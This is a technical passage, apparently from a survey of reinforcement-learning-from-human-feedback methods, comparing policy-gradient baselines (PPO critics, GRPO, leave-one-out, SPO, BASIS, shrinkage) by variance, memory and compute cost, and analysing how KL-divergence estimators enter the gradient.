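Much of the case for using these averages in RLHF goes back to Ahmadian and colleagues, who compared them with PPO in 2024. They trained two base models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. One dataset was TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation data from the early RLHF work, and the other was HH, a set of dialogues that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then judged responses to 1,000 test prompts against reference responses from the datasets. The percentages of wins were:

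| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Leave-one-out, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient, learned critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RAFT samples k responses and fine-tunes on the best one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the labelled pairs without a reward model or sampling.

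In the fourth and fifth rows, a single running average, shared by all prompts, did as well as a trained critic used only as a baseline. Either baselines hardly matter in this setting or the critic was poor. The leave-one-out results are evidence against the first explanation, though those runs also learned from two or four responses per prompt.

RAFT is a fairer comparison for leave-one-out because both can use the same number of responses. Averaged over the three columns, leave-one-out won 61.9% of comparisons at k = 4 and RAFT won 59.5%. At k = 2, the figures were 61.3% and 56.1%. RAFT keeps only the highest-ranked response, and random noise in the rewards can change which response that is. When Ahmadian and colleagues added such noise, RAFT's performance fell more than leave-one-out's.

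In a separate experiment, they trained Llama-7B on HH with PPO at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, where a lower λ replaces more of the later rewards with the critic's predictions. Reward increased with λ. They argue that RLHF starts from a model that already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so noise is a smaller problem than bias. However, an inaccurate critic would also produce this ranking. Yuan and colleagues, who pretrained their critic, later found that λ = 0.99 worked much better than λ = 1 on long mathematical reasoning.

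The size of PPO's defeat may also be misleading. On HH with Llama, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for leave-one-out with k = 4. Most judges would mark down such short responses, and the fault that produced them probably has little to do with PPO's baseline. Smaller gaps are within the noise, because the standard error of a win rate is about 1.6 points with 1,000 comparisons, and on HH with Pythia two responses per prompt beat four. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human preferences or study over-optimisation of the reward model. Their base models date from 2023, and the context limit of 512 tokens left no room for long reasoning.

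Later comparisons are less one-sided. Hu and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model with a reward model and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 |
| REINFORCE++, batch mean | 1 | 46.7 |
| ReMax | 1, plus 1 greedy | 45.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 44.6 |

Here one response per prompt and a batch mean matched GRPO, with a much smaller rise in KL divergence. The ranking changes on harder tasks. For a 7-billion-parameter model learning to solve competition mathematics with Python tools, Hu and colleagues recommend sampling a group of responses per prompt. Their group variant averaged 24.1% on the test problems, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. However, they were testing their own method, and the group variant also implements the KL penalty differently from GRPO, so its lead may not come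 from the baseline. PPO does not always come last, since methods with better-trained critics from 2025 and 2026 beat GRPO on several reasoning benchmarks.

### When every response gets the same reward

If all k responses to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, every leave-one-out advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. For right-or-wrong rewards this happens with probability

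p^k + (1 − p)^k

If rewards are binary and each response succeeds with probability p, all the responses in a group of k = 8 receive the same reward less than 1% of the time at p = 0.5, but 43% of the time at p = 0.1. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) reports that the share of responses in such groups rose from about 60% to over 80% while an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO.

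DAPO deals with this by dynamic sampling, which keeps generating responses until a group contains both right and wrong answers. Xu and Ding calculate that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses on average, where p is the prompt's success rate. That is three responses at a success rate of 50%, about ten at 10% and about a hundred at 1%.

Groups with equal rewards waste computing time, but the statistical loss is easy to overstate. Han and Hu's variance formula for a plain leave-one-out baseline averages over every possible group, including these. If the length of the score is unrelated to the reward and the gradient is small compared with the noise, the formula gives k/(k − 1) times the variance of an exact expected-reward baseline. For eight responses that is 14% more, whatever the success rate. Xu and Ding estimate that, at p = 0.1 with eight responses, GRPO's gradient has nearly twice the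 variance of one with a good per-prompt baseline, and they attribute most of this to groups with equal rewards. That looks too high for a plain leave-one-out baseline. A group of eight wrong answers to a hard prompt carries little information anyway, because with the exact baseline of 0.1 each would get a weight of only −0.1.

### Estimating a prompt's value from one response

Training usually passes over the same prompts several times, so an algorithm can compute a prompt's baseline from the policy's earlier results on it. Xu and Ding's method, SPO, keeps two running counts for each prompt, one of right answers (a) and one of wrong answers (c). Its baseline is the estimated success rate, a/(a + c). After each response, SPO multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor and adds 1 to the appropriate count. The factor is lower when the policy has changed more, in KL divergence, since it last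 responded to the prompt. It lies between 0.875 and 0.96, which gives the counts an effective memory of about 8 to 25 responses.

Suppose the counts for a prompt are 2 right and 6 wrong, so the baseline is 0.25. If the next response is right, its advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. With a forgetting factor of 0.875, the counts then become 2.75 and 5.25, and the baseline for the next visit is about 0.34. SPO computes the advantage before it updates the counts, so the baseline never includes the response it applies to. The starting counts come from eight responses per prompt, sampled from the initial model.

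Xu and Ding compared SPO with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, which could run Python code while solving mathematics problems. Each training step used 2,048 responses. SPO sampled one response to each of 2,048 prompts, while GRPO sampled eight to each of 256. On five competition benchmarks, average accuracy was 56.0% for SPO and 55.7% for GRPO. When the model answered each problem 32 times and only the most common answer counted, SPO scored 63.8% and GRPO 60.4%. The two methods are about equal on average accuracy, which measures what training rewards, though Xu and Ding emphasise the most-common-answer result.

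The comparison also doesn't isolate the baseline, because SPO favours training prompts with middling success rates. Smaller experiments isolate it better. Accuracy fell sharply when the per-prompt estimate was removed. Training without the eight starting responses was unstable at first and never fully caught up.

BASIS, which Gong and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also samples one response per prompt, but it learns from the other prompts in the batch. It starts from a rough value V̂_i for each prompt and corrects all of them by a common factor:

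b_i = V̂_i × (Σ_{j≠i} V̂_j r_j/σ_j²) / (Σ_{j≠i} V̂_j²/σ_j²)

where σ_j² is the estimated variance of prompt j's reward, V̂_j(1 − V̂_j). The fraction is a least-squares fit of the rewards to the rough values. If the other prompts' rewards come in 20% higher than predicted, the baseline for prompt i rises by 20% too.

The rough values come from the formula for the optimal policy π*. Before training, BASIS samples responses from the reference model to estimate each prompt's initial success rate p₀. The success rate under π* is then

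p₀ e^(1/β) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ e^(1/β))

For p₀ = 0.2 this gives 0.40 at β = 1 and 0.65 at β = 0.5. In BASIS, β serves only to indicate how far training has progressed. At every step the algorithm picks the β whose predictions best fit the latest rewards, and this value generally falls as the policy improves. Gong and colleagues point out that choosing β from the same batch means the baseline is no longer strictly independent of the response. Choosing β from the previous batch would fix this.

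The estimates were tested on a 7-billion-parameter model partway through training, whose true success rates were measured with 256 responses per prompt. BASIS had a squared error 69% lower than the batch mean. Its error was also lower than that of GRPO or leave-one-out averages from eight responses.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with three algorithms: GRPO; GPG, which drops PPO's importance ratios; and GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole response. Every run used 512 responses per step. BASIS trained for 150 steps and the others for 300. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in per cent:

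| Algorithm | Group mean, k = 8 | No baseline, k = 1 | Batch mean, k = 1 | BASIS, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 19.2 | 43.1 | 47.3 |
| GPG | 49.2 | 22.7 | 46.3 | 48.3 |
| GSPO | 50.2 | 45.8 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

In the first two rows, BASIS roughly matched the group mean after half as many steps. In the third, which used GSPO, BASIS fell behind the batch mean, and even the runs without a baseline reached 45.8%. The benefit of a better baseline evidently depends on the rest of the algorithm. The group mean beat the batch mean in all three rows, unlike in Hu and colleagues' chat experiment. A shared baseline does worst when problems vary widely in difficulty, as mathematics problems do.

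Gong and colleagues also tried BASIS with a reward model on the HH data. Late in training, BASIS reached higher rewards than REINFORCE with no baseline or with a batch-mean baseline.

### Shrinking the group mean towards the batch mean

A group mean is right on average but noisy, and a batch mean is steady but wrong for most prompts. Zeng and colleagues mix the two:

b_i = (1 − α) × (mean reward of the other responses to the prompt) + α × (mean reward of the other prompts)

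The idea comes from the James–Stein estimator, a classical result in statistics. When one estimates several averages at once, pulling each of them towards their common mean lowers the total error. (TETHER, the mixture of a group average with a critic, works on a similar principle.) The best weight for a large batch is

α = v/(v + s)

where v is the variance of the leave-one-out mean, averaged over prompts, and s is the variance of the true expected rewards across prompts. Zeng and colleagues estimate both from the other prompts in the batch, so the baseline stays independent of the response and the gradient stays unbiased.

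Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.2 and half have 0.8, with four responses to each. Then v is 0.16/3 = 0.053, s is 0.09 and α is 0.37. Shrinkage cuts the squared error of the baseline by 37%, from 0.053 to 0.034. The gradient improves less, because most of its noise comes from the responses themselves. If score lengths are unrelated to rewards, shrinkage cuts the gradient's variance by about 9%, while knowing the success rates exactly would cut it by 25%. With 16 responses per prompt, α drops to 0.11 and a better baseline would help little.

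Zeng and colleagues tested three Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, with 64 prompts per batch and four responses per prompt. The shrinkage baseline outperformed leave-one-out across models and benchmarks. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) uses the same kind of baseline to learn sampling schedules. It proves that, under its assumptions, the baseline has lower expected squared error than leave-one-out for any finite number of responses. Shrinkage needs no extra responses and almost no computing time, so even a modest gain justifies using it when groups are small.

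### Weighting rewards by the size of their scores

All these methods aim at the expected reward, which is not the baseline with the least variance. The optimal one weights each reward by the squared length of the response's score. With a group of responses, a practical version is

b = (Σ_i W_i R_i) / (Σ_i W_i)

where W_i approximates the squared length for response i. A method called OPO, from 2025, uses the number of tokens in the response. Li and colleagues instead add up a quantity for each token that they compute from the model's output probabilities, and they find response length a poor substitute for it. Responses of the same length had very different totals, and within a group the longer responses could have the smaller ones.

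Their own method goes a step further and gives each token position its own baseline, with weights that count only the tokens up to that point. They tested it against the alternatives with groups of 16. The averages of the best scores on four mathematics benchmarks were:

| Baseline | Qwen3-8B, text only | Qwen2.5-7B, with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 54.6 | 45.9 |
| GRPO | 57.0 | 45.6 |
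| Weighted, one baseline per response | 58.6 | 47.5 |
| OPO, weighted by length | 60.1 | 48.1 |
| Weighted, one baseline per token position | 61.5 | 58.4 |

The third row separates the effect of weighting from that of token-level baselines. Weighting alone gained 4.0 points over leave-one-out without tools and 1.6 with tools. Most of the remaining gain in the second column comes from letting the baseline vary along the response. OPO's scores are some evidence against Li and colleagues' argument, because the measure they consider worse beat the one they consider better on both models. However, these are peak scores, and in a separate comparison the runs that weighted by length collapsed early.

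A weighted mean that includes the response's own reward biases the gradient's direction, unlike a plain group mean. With two samples of the toy prompt, the expected update is (−0.129, 0.078, 0.051), whereas the plain group mean gives (−0.150, 0.075, 0.075), exactly half the true gradient. The weighted mean makes the update for C, the best response, too small because C's long score vector pulls the baseline towards C's own reward. Li and colleagues accept this bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Leaving each response out of its own weighted mean would remove it.

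## What each baseline costs in memory and computing time

Comparisons of baselines usually give every method the same number of responses or training steps. These comparisons don't fully account for the memory a critic takes up and the computing time it adds to every step, or for the generation time a group average uses on repeated responses instead of new prompts.

### Memory per parameter

Most language models are trained with the Adam optimiser in mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and keeps more precise 32-bit numbers for the updates. For each parameter, the GPUs hold 16 bytes: 2 each for the 16-bit weight and its gradient, and 4 each for a 32-bit copy of the weight, Adam's running average of the gradient, and its running average of the squared gradient. For a frozen model, they hold only the 2-byte weight.

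At 7 billion parameters, a trained model therefore takes 112 GB and a frozen one takes 14 GB. With four models of this size, the totals in GB are:

| Set-up | Policy | Critic | Reference | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a trained critic | 112 | 112 | 14 | 14 | 252 |
| PPO with a frozen critic | 112 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 154 |
| No critic | 112 | – | 14 | 14 | 140 |
| No critic and no reference | 112 | – | – | 14 | 126 |

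Removing the critic reduces memory use by 44%. Dropping the reference policy as well saves only another 14 GB, so memory is a weak reason to give up the KL penalty. Freezing the critic instead of removing it saves most of the 44%, and using a single frozen model as both reward model and critic saves all of it.

This account leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a network keeps for the backward pass. They can take as much memory as the models. Santacroce and colleagues estimated that full PPO on Llama 7B would need 220 GB per GPU even with one response at a time, and that activations would take up 101 GB of that.

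The account also leaves out the generation cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess them for each new one. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 34 GB for eight responses of 8,000 tokens. Many newer models have smaller caches, and the system can free this memory before the update begins.

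### Sharding, offloading and adapters

Sharding splits a model's stored state among several GPUs. With eight GPUs, the 252 GB in the example with the critic becomes 31.5 GB per GPU, and the 140 GB without it becomes 17.5 GB. Removing the critic saves the same percentage however many GPUs are used, but the saving per GPU falls from 14 GB with eight GPUs to 1.75 GB with 64. On a large cluster, the critic's computing time is likely to matter more than its memory.

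Offloading moves state to the host machine's ordinary memory while the GPU does not need it. It suits frozen models best, because each runs only once per batch and its weights never change, so they don't have to be copied back to the host. Offloading a trained critic takes longer because its optimiser state also has to be moved in both directions.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) affect memory use much more. They are small matrices added to a model's frozen weights, and training updates only the adapters. Four separate 7-billion-parameter models then need about 56 GB plus the adapters, and Santacroce and colleagues measured 53 GB with Llama 7B. They point out that the policy without its adapter is the reference, and the critic without its adapter is the reward model, so two sets of weights are enough. Their main method, Hydra-PPO, uses one model with two output layers, one for tokens and one for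 rewards, and gives the policy and the critic an adapter each. It needed 16 GB for all four roles. Removing either the critic or the reference from this arrangement saves almost no memory.

The freed memory allowed batches of four responses instead of one, which cut the time per response from 18.8 to 6.5 seconds. With GPT-4 as the judge, Hydra-PPO won more comparisons than ordinary LoRA on the 7-billion-parameter model (55.5% to 50.7% on average) but fewer on a 1.3-billion-parameter model (52.3% to 56.6%). Sharing one adapter between the policy and the critic saved another 1.6 GB, but on the larger model that version averaged only 46.5%, below the supervised model's 48.6%. Santacroce and colleagues did not run PPO without adapters, so their results do not show how much the adapters themselves reduce quality.

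### Computing time per step

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a forward and backward pass together take about six. In a PPO step, running all four models forward over the finished responses takes eight operations, and the two updates add twelve. Removing the critic reduces the total from 20 to 12, or by 40%. Running time falls by less because every method also has to generate responses, which takes little arithmetic but is slow.

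Much of the measured evidence comes from methods that keep a critic but freeze it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, trained a value model on preference data in advance and used its frozen estimate for each token directly as the advantage, with no separate reward model. They called this decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO). They compared it with PPO, with GRPO at five responses per prompt, and with ReMax, which generates one extra greedy response. On eight A100 GPUs, the memory per GPU and the time per step were:

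| Method | 8B model: memory (GB) | 8B model: time (s) | 3B model: memory (GB) | 3B model: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79.0 | 70.2 | 41.4 | 23.0 |
| ReMax | 61.2 | 66.0 | 26.9 | 44.1 |
| GRPO | 64.4 | 57.9 | 28.2 | 22.2 |
| DVPO | 60.5 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 13.0 |

The three methods without a trained critic used 19–23% less memory than PPO on the larger model and 32–35% less on the smaller one. The times are harder to interpret. ReMax took nearly twice as long as PPO on the smaller model, perhaps because it generates two responses per prompt. But GRPO generates five and was faster than ReMax, when it should have been slower if each step covered the same number of prompts. The batch size may have counted responses instead. A GRPO step would then have covered fewer prompts, and the times would not rank the methods fairly.

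DVPO's value estimate depends on the token it scores, so it is not a baseline, and errors in it change the average gradient. DVPO still scored higher than PPO on three chat benchmarks with each of four starting models, although some margins were tiny.

### A reward model that doubles as the critic

A frozen critic can avoid this bias if it serves only as a baseline and the reward still comes from the finished response. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) used a single model as both the critic and the reward model. An ordinary reward model would make a poor critic, because its training loss uses only its output at the last token. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model scored only the first half of two responses, it picked the better one 51% of the time. Nikulkov added two terms to the loss, which pull the output at each token towards the final score and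 towards the output at the next token. Accuracy on half-responses rose to 85%, and accuracy on complete responses stayed at about 92.5%.

Nikulkov then ran PPO with Llama 3.1 8B in every role, on eight H100 GPUs, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens:

| Critic | Peak GPU memory (GB) | Step time (s) | Critic update (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trained model | 75.1 | 66.4 | 12.4 |
| Frozen reward model with a trained adapter | 54.9 | 67.7 | 13.0 |
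| Frozen reward model alone | 54.8 | 54.1 | 0 |

Removing an 8-billion-parameter critic should save 16 GB per GPU if its state is split evenly over eight GPUs. The measured saving was 20 GB, and the critic's activations probably explain the other 4 GB. The adapter saved as much memory as the frozen model did, but it saved no time. Nikulkov attributes the lack of a speedup partly to an inefficient implementation.

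Nikulkov used λ = 1, so errors in the frozen critic could make the gradient noisier but not biased. The KL penalty was a separate loss term, so the critic only had to predict the raw reward. The frozen version reached about the same reward on held-out prompts as regular PPO, with 26% less KL divergence. An AI judge separately compared finished policies from the adapter version and regular PPO, preferring the adapter version's responses 33.7% of the time and regular PPO's 34.3%. The frozen version needs fewer computing resources than the adapter version, but its reward-model scores are the only evidence of its quality.

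### A critic that also supplies the reward

Li, Li and colleagues (September 2026) replaced the reward as well in *Unlocking the Critic*. (This is not the group behind the optimal token baseline.) Their method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), starts with a critic already trained to predict whether an automatic checker will accept a mathematics answer, and keeps it frozen. The critic's prediction at the last token determines whether the response gets a reward of 1 or 0, and its earlier predictions serve as baselines.

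They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight A100 GPUs, with 128 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and at most 5,120 tokens per response. There was no KL penalty, so no reference model ran. The median times in seconds were:

| Part of the step | PPO | RFPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 181 | 176 |
| Policy's log-probabilities | 43 | 42 |
| Critic's predictions | 38 | 37 |
| Policy update | 160 | 156 |
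| Critic update | 151 | – |
| Whole step | 582 | 421 |

Step time fell by 28%, almost entirely because RFPO has no critic update. The memory reserved on each GPU fell from 32.4 to 23.0 GB. Li and colleagues attribute 7 GB of this drop to the critic's gradients and optimiser state and the rest to its activations. However, peak memory in use fell only from 22.0 to 18.9 GB, so some of the reserved memory was probably spare.

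Training the critic took 800 steps of ordinary PPO, with 563,200 checked responses, and used 901 GPU-hours plus 38 for validation. A 300-step run then took 281 GPU-hours with RFPO and 388 with PPO. The saving of 107 GPU-hours per run makes up for the preparation after nine runs. Counting all the preparation against RFPO is harsh, because it also produced the policy from which both methods started. Still, a team that plans only one training run has little to gain from RFPO.

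After 300 steps, RFPO averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks and PPO averaged 41.8%. The starting policy had scored 40.0%, so neither method improved it much, and the comparison is weak evidence of which is better.

Using the critic as the reward is riskier than using it as a baseline, because the policy can learn to exploit the critic's errors. The critic gave longer responses lower scores even when they were equally correct. In an early run with the raw score as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps and validation accuracy fell by 17 points. RFPO therefore corrects the score for length before applying a threshold. Even so, the share of responses it rewarded exceeded the true success rate by at most 1 point at first and by about 5 points by step 300.

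### What group averages spend instead

In these timings, PPO's critic took 189 of the 582 seconds, counting both its predictions and its update. Without it, the same GPUs could have processed about 48% more responses in the same time, enough to cut the variance of the gradient estimate by almost a third.

When every prompt already has eight responses, a critic that predicts only each prompt's success rate is unlikely to justify its extra memory and computing time, since leave-one-out gives only about 14% more variance than an exact baseline. To justify them, the critic has to give useful credit to individual tokens or make it possible to sample fewer responses per prompt.

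With a fixed number of prompts, sampling a group of eight responses per prompt requires eight times as much generation as sampling one. With a fixed total of 1,024 responses, generation takes about the same computing time either way, but groups of eight cover only 128 prompts instead of 1,024. Groups also save some computing time on processing prompts, since the responses in a group can share one cache of the prompt.

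Groups can also leave finished responses waiting. A system that generates a whole batch before each update has to wait for the slowest response with or without groups, but many systems update the policy while other responses are still being generated. In these systems, if one response in ten is very long, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one long response, and about half of the short responses have to wait for a long one before their baselines are available. The policy keeps changing during the wait, so these responses come from an increasingly outdated version. Venkatraman and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer value functions, which do not need groups.

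A critic can even score a response before it ends. When Li and colleagues lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens, about half of RFPO's training responses were unfinished, and the frozen critic scored them at the cut-off. Validation used a limit of 12,288 tokens:

| Method | Training limit (tokens) | Average validation accuracy | GPU-hours for 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFPO | 4,096 | 47.6% | 264 |
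| PPO | 4,096 | 46.6% | 327 |
| PPO | 5,120 | 48.3% | 388 |

The method failed at a limit of 1,024 tokens, where fewer than 1% of responses finished. In a run at that limit, which used the critic's raw score as the reward, validation accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

### Splitting a budget between prompts and responses

Tang and colleagues analyse how to divide a sampling budget between n prompts and k responses to each. Their bound on the error in estimating the objective is proportional to

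√(1/n) + √(1/(nk))

If every response takes the same compute and reading prompts takes none, the budget fixes nk. Only the first term can then change, and it is smallest when there are as many prompts as possible, so k = 1 is best.

Suppose instead that reading a prompt costs c_p and writing a response costs c_r. The best number of responses is then

k = (c_p/c_r)^(2/3)

or 1 if the formula gives less. A second rule takes account of where the variance comes from:

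k = √((c_p/c_r) × (v_r/v_p))

Here v_r is the average variance among responses to one prompt, and v_p is the variance of the expected result between prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.2 and half have 0.8, and the KL term is negligible. Then v_r is 0.16 and v_p is 0.09. If processing a prompt takes nine times as much computing time as generating a response, the first rule gives 4.3 responses per prompt and the second gives 4. The ratio might be this high for a long document with a one-line answer, but in reasoning tasks the response usually takes far more computing time than the prompt, so one response per prompt is best.

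This analysis concerns the error in the objective, not in its gradient, and it does not include a baseline. A leave-one-out baseline needs at least two responses. To find the best group size for the gradient, one can extend the covariance formula from Choi and colleagues. Write W and D for its within-prompt and between-prompt variances, and B for the total number of responses. A leave-one-out baseline multiplies W by about k/(k − 1), so the total variance is roughly

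(1/B) × [W k/(k − 1) + k D]

This is smallest at k = 1 + √(W/D). The next table compares the best group size with an exact prompt-level baseline, which needs only one response per prompt. The variances are in units of D/B.

| W/D | Best group size | Variance with leave-one-out | Variance with an exact baseline, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 49 | 8 | 64 | 50 |

An exact baseline reduces the variance by 38% in the first case and 22% in the second. Based on the timings from Li and colleagues, a critic has to reduce the variance by about 32% to justify its computing time. A perfect prompt-level critic would just manage this in the first case but not in the second, and a real critic would reduce the variance by less. Running success counts, such as those in SPO, also work with one response per prompt and need much less computation than a critic.

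### The baselines side by side

The table assumes on-policy training with one reward at the end of each response. Sampling responses adds noise to every method, so the variance column gives the main source of additional noise. Bias is relative to the gradient of the original objective.

| Baseline | Extra trained model | Responses per prompt | Bias | Main source of extra variance | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
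| Moving average | None | 1 | None | Differences between prompts | Per response |
| Batch mean | None | 1 | Slightly smaller gradient | Differences between prompts | Per response |
| Greedy response (ReMax) | None | 1, plus 1 greedy | None | Greedy response may be untypical | Per response |
| Leave-one-out | None | 2 or more | None | Small groups and fewer prompts | Per response |
| Group mean | None | 2 or more | Gradient smaller by a known factor | Small groups and fewer prompts | Per response |
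| Group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation | None | 2 or more | Changes the weight of each prompt | Small groups and fewer prompts | Per response |
| Running success counts (SPO) | None | 1 | None | Outdated counts | Per response |
| Regression on hidden states (POISE) | A small regression | 2 | None | Prediction errors | Per response |
| Prompt-only critic | Critic | 1 | None | Critic's errors | Per response |
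| Token-level critic, λ = 1 | Critic | 1 | None | Critic's errors | Per token |
| Token-level critic, λ below 1 | Critic | 1 | From the critic's errors | Critic's errors, with less noise from later tokens | Per token |
| Frozen critic as baseline only, λ = 1 | None during reinforcement learning | 1 | None | Critic's errors as the policy drifts | Per token |
| Frozen critic as baseline and substitute reward (RFPO) | None during reinforcement learning | 1 | From errors in the substitute reward | Critic's errors as the policy drifts | Per token |

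## How the KL term enters the gradient

The gradient of the full objective weights each response's score by its KL-penalised reward, with the log-ratio inside that reward held constant. Many codebases instead estimate the KL divergence from the sampled responses, add β times the estimate to the loss, and differentiate the result. This usually gives a different expected gradient, and with the most obvious estimate, the penalty contributes nothing to it.

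### Three estimates of one divergence

In a 2020 blog post, John Schulman described three ways to estimate the divergence from a single response sampled from the policy. Write u for π_ref(y)/π_θ(y), the reference's probability of the response divided by the policy's. Then

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 is the familiar log-ratio, log(π_θ/π_ref), and its average is the KL divergence by definition. k3 adds u − 1 to it. The average of u under the policy is Σ_y π_θ(y) × π_ref(y)/π_θ(y) = 1, so the extra term averages to zero. It is a control variate, like a baseline. k3 is also never negative, because log u is at most u − 1.

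For the mixed policy (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and the reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the values are:

| Response | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.099 | 0.603 | 0.432 |
| Average | | | 0.237 | 0.270 | 0.237 |
| Variance | | | 0.483 | 0.055 | 0.029 |

On average, k2 overestimates the KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that the average of k2 is half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the squared KL, which here is 0.242 + 0.028. k3 has the right average and about a seventeenth of k1's variance. InstructGPT used k1, but DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, chose k3.

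This advantage depends on the policy staying near the reference. If the policy has moved to (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), the true divergence is 2.16. 98% of samples then give k3 = 1.38, while the rare samples of A and B give 54.9 and 25.6. The variance of k3 is 33.9, against 0.72 for k1. A small batch will probably contain no A or B and so underestimate the divergence.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found this pattern in a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews. With one response per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability, but missing rare responses would also lower it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, found the same pattern with two normal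 distributions whose true divergence is 1.134. In four runs of 10,000 samples, k1 was always within 0.01 of the true value, while k3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98.

### In the reward or in the loss

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and a good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good estimate of its gradient. The parameters affect the average of an estimate k in two ways: they appear in its formula, and they determine which responses the policy produces. By the product rule,

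∇E[k] = E[k ∇ log π_θ(y)] + E[∇k]

When k is part of the reward, it is a fixed weight on the score function, so the gradient includes only the first average. Putting k in the loss gives only the second, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling step. The score, written s, has an average of zero.

The derivative of k1 is s, since the reference policy does not depend on θ. The second average is therefore E[s], which is zero. Putting k1 in the reward thus gives the whole gradient, E[k1 s], while putting it in the loss adds only zero-mean noise to the gradient.

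By the chain rule, the derivative of k2 is k1 s. Differentiating k2 in the loss therefore gives each response the same gradient as putting k1 in the reward, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence. Tang and Munos prove this for on-policy samples, as do Liu and colleagues.

For k3, the derivative is (1 − u)s, and its average is

−E[u s] = −Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇ log π_θ(y) = ∇KL(π_ref || π_θ)

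This is the gradient of the forward KL. Because GRPO puts k3 in the loss, its penalty follows this gradient, not the gradient of the reverse KL in the stated objective.

With one logit per response, the expected gradients at the mixed policy are:

| Estimate and placement | A | B | C | Gradient of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.26 | Reverse KL, as intended |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
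| k2 in the loss | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.26 | Reverse KL, as intended |
| k3 in the reward | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.06 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |
| k3 in the loss | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Forward KL |

Training moves the logits against these gradients, so a negative entry means the penalty makes the response more likely. With the rewards included and β = 1, the correct gradient of the objective is (−0.02, −0.02, 0.04). Using k3 in the loss changes it to (0.00, −0.10, 0.10), which pushes C up more than twice as hard and B down about five times as hard. Training then settles at the forward-KL optimum, (0.27, 0.25, 0.48), instead of the objective's optimum, (0.28, 0.38, 0.34).

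k3 in the reward is worse, because the entry for A has the wrong sign. The policy produces A half as often as the reference does, so the penalty should raise A. But k3 is positive for departures in either direction, and A's value of 0.307 is above the average, so the penalty makes A rarer still. As A becomes rarer its k3 grows, and so does the push away from the reference.

Tang and Munos show that the penalty in GRPO is accidental, because it comes entirely from the term u − 1, which was added to k1 only to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any number c leaves the average of k1 + c(u − 1) equal to the KL divergence. Differentiating this estimate in the loss, however, gives c times the gradient of the forward KL. GRPO uses c = 1, so setting c = 0 removes the penalty and setting c = 2 doubles it.

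Liu and colleagues describe k3 in the loss as a first-order approximation to the correct penalty. The correct weight on the score is −log u and the approximate one is 1 − u. The two nearly agree when u is close to 1 but differ greatly when it is far from 1. For a response that the policy produces 100 times as often as the reference, the correct weight is 4.6 and the approximate one is 0.99. For a response that the policy produces a hundredth as often, they are −4.6 and −99.

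k1 in the reward has a practical advantage over k2 in the loss, although the two are equivalent before any baseline. With k1 in the reward, the baseline can use KL-penalised rewards. With k2 in the loss, it usually comes from raw rewards, which leaves more noise near the optimal policy.

The placement also matters if the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation σ within a group, as the original GRPO does. A KL term in the loss is not divided by σ, so the effective penalty coefficient for each prompt is βσ. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, this is half of β at a success rate of 50% and a tenth of β at 1%. A KL term in the reward is divided along with the rest of the reward.

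### The effect of a token on later tokens

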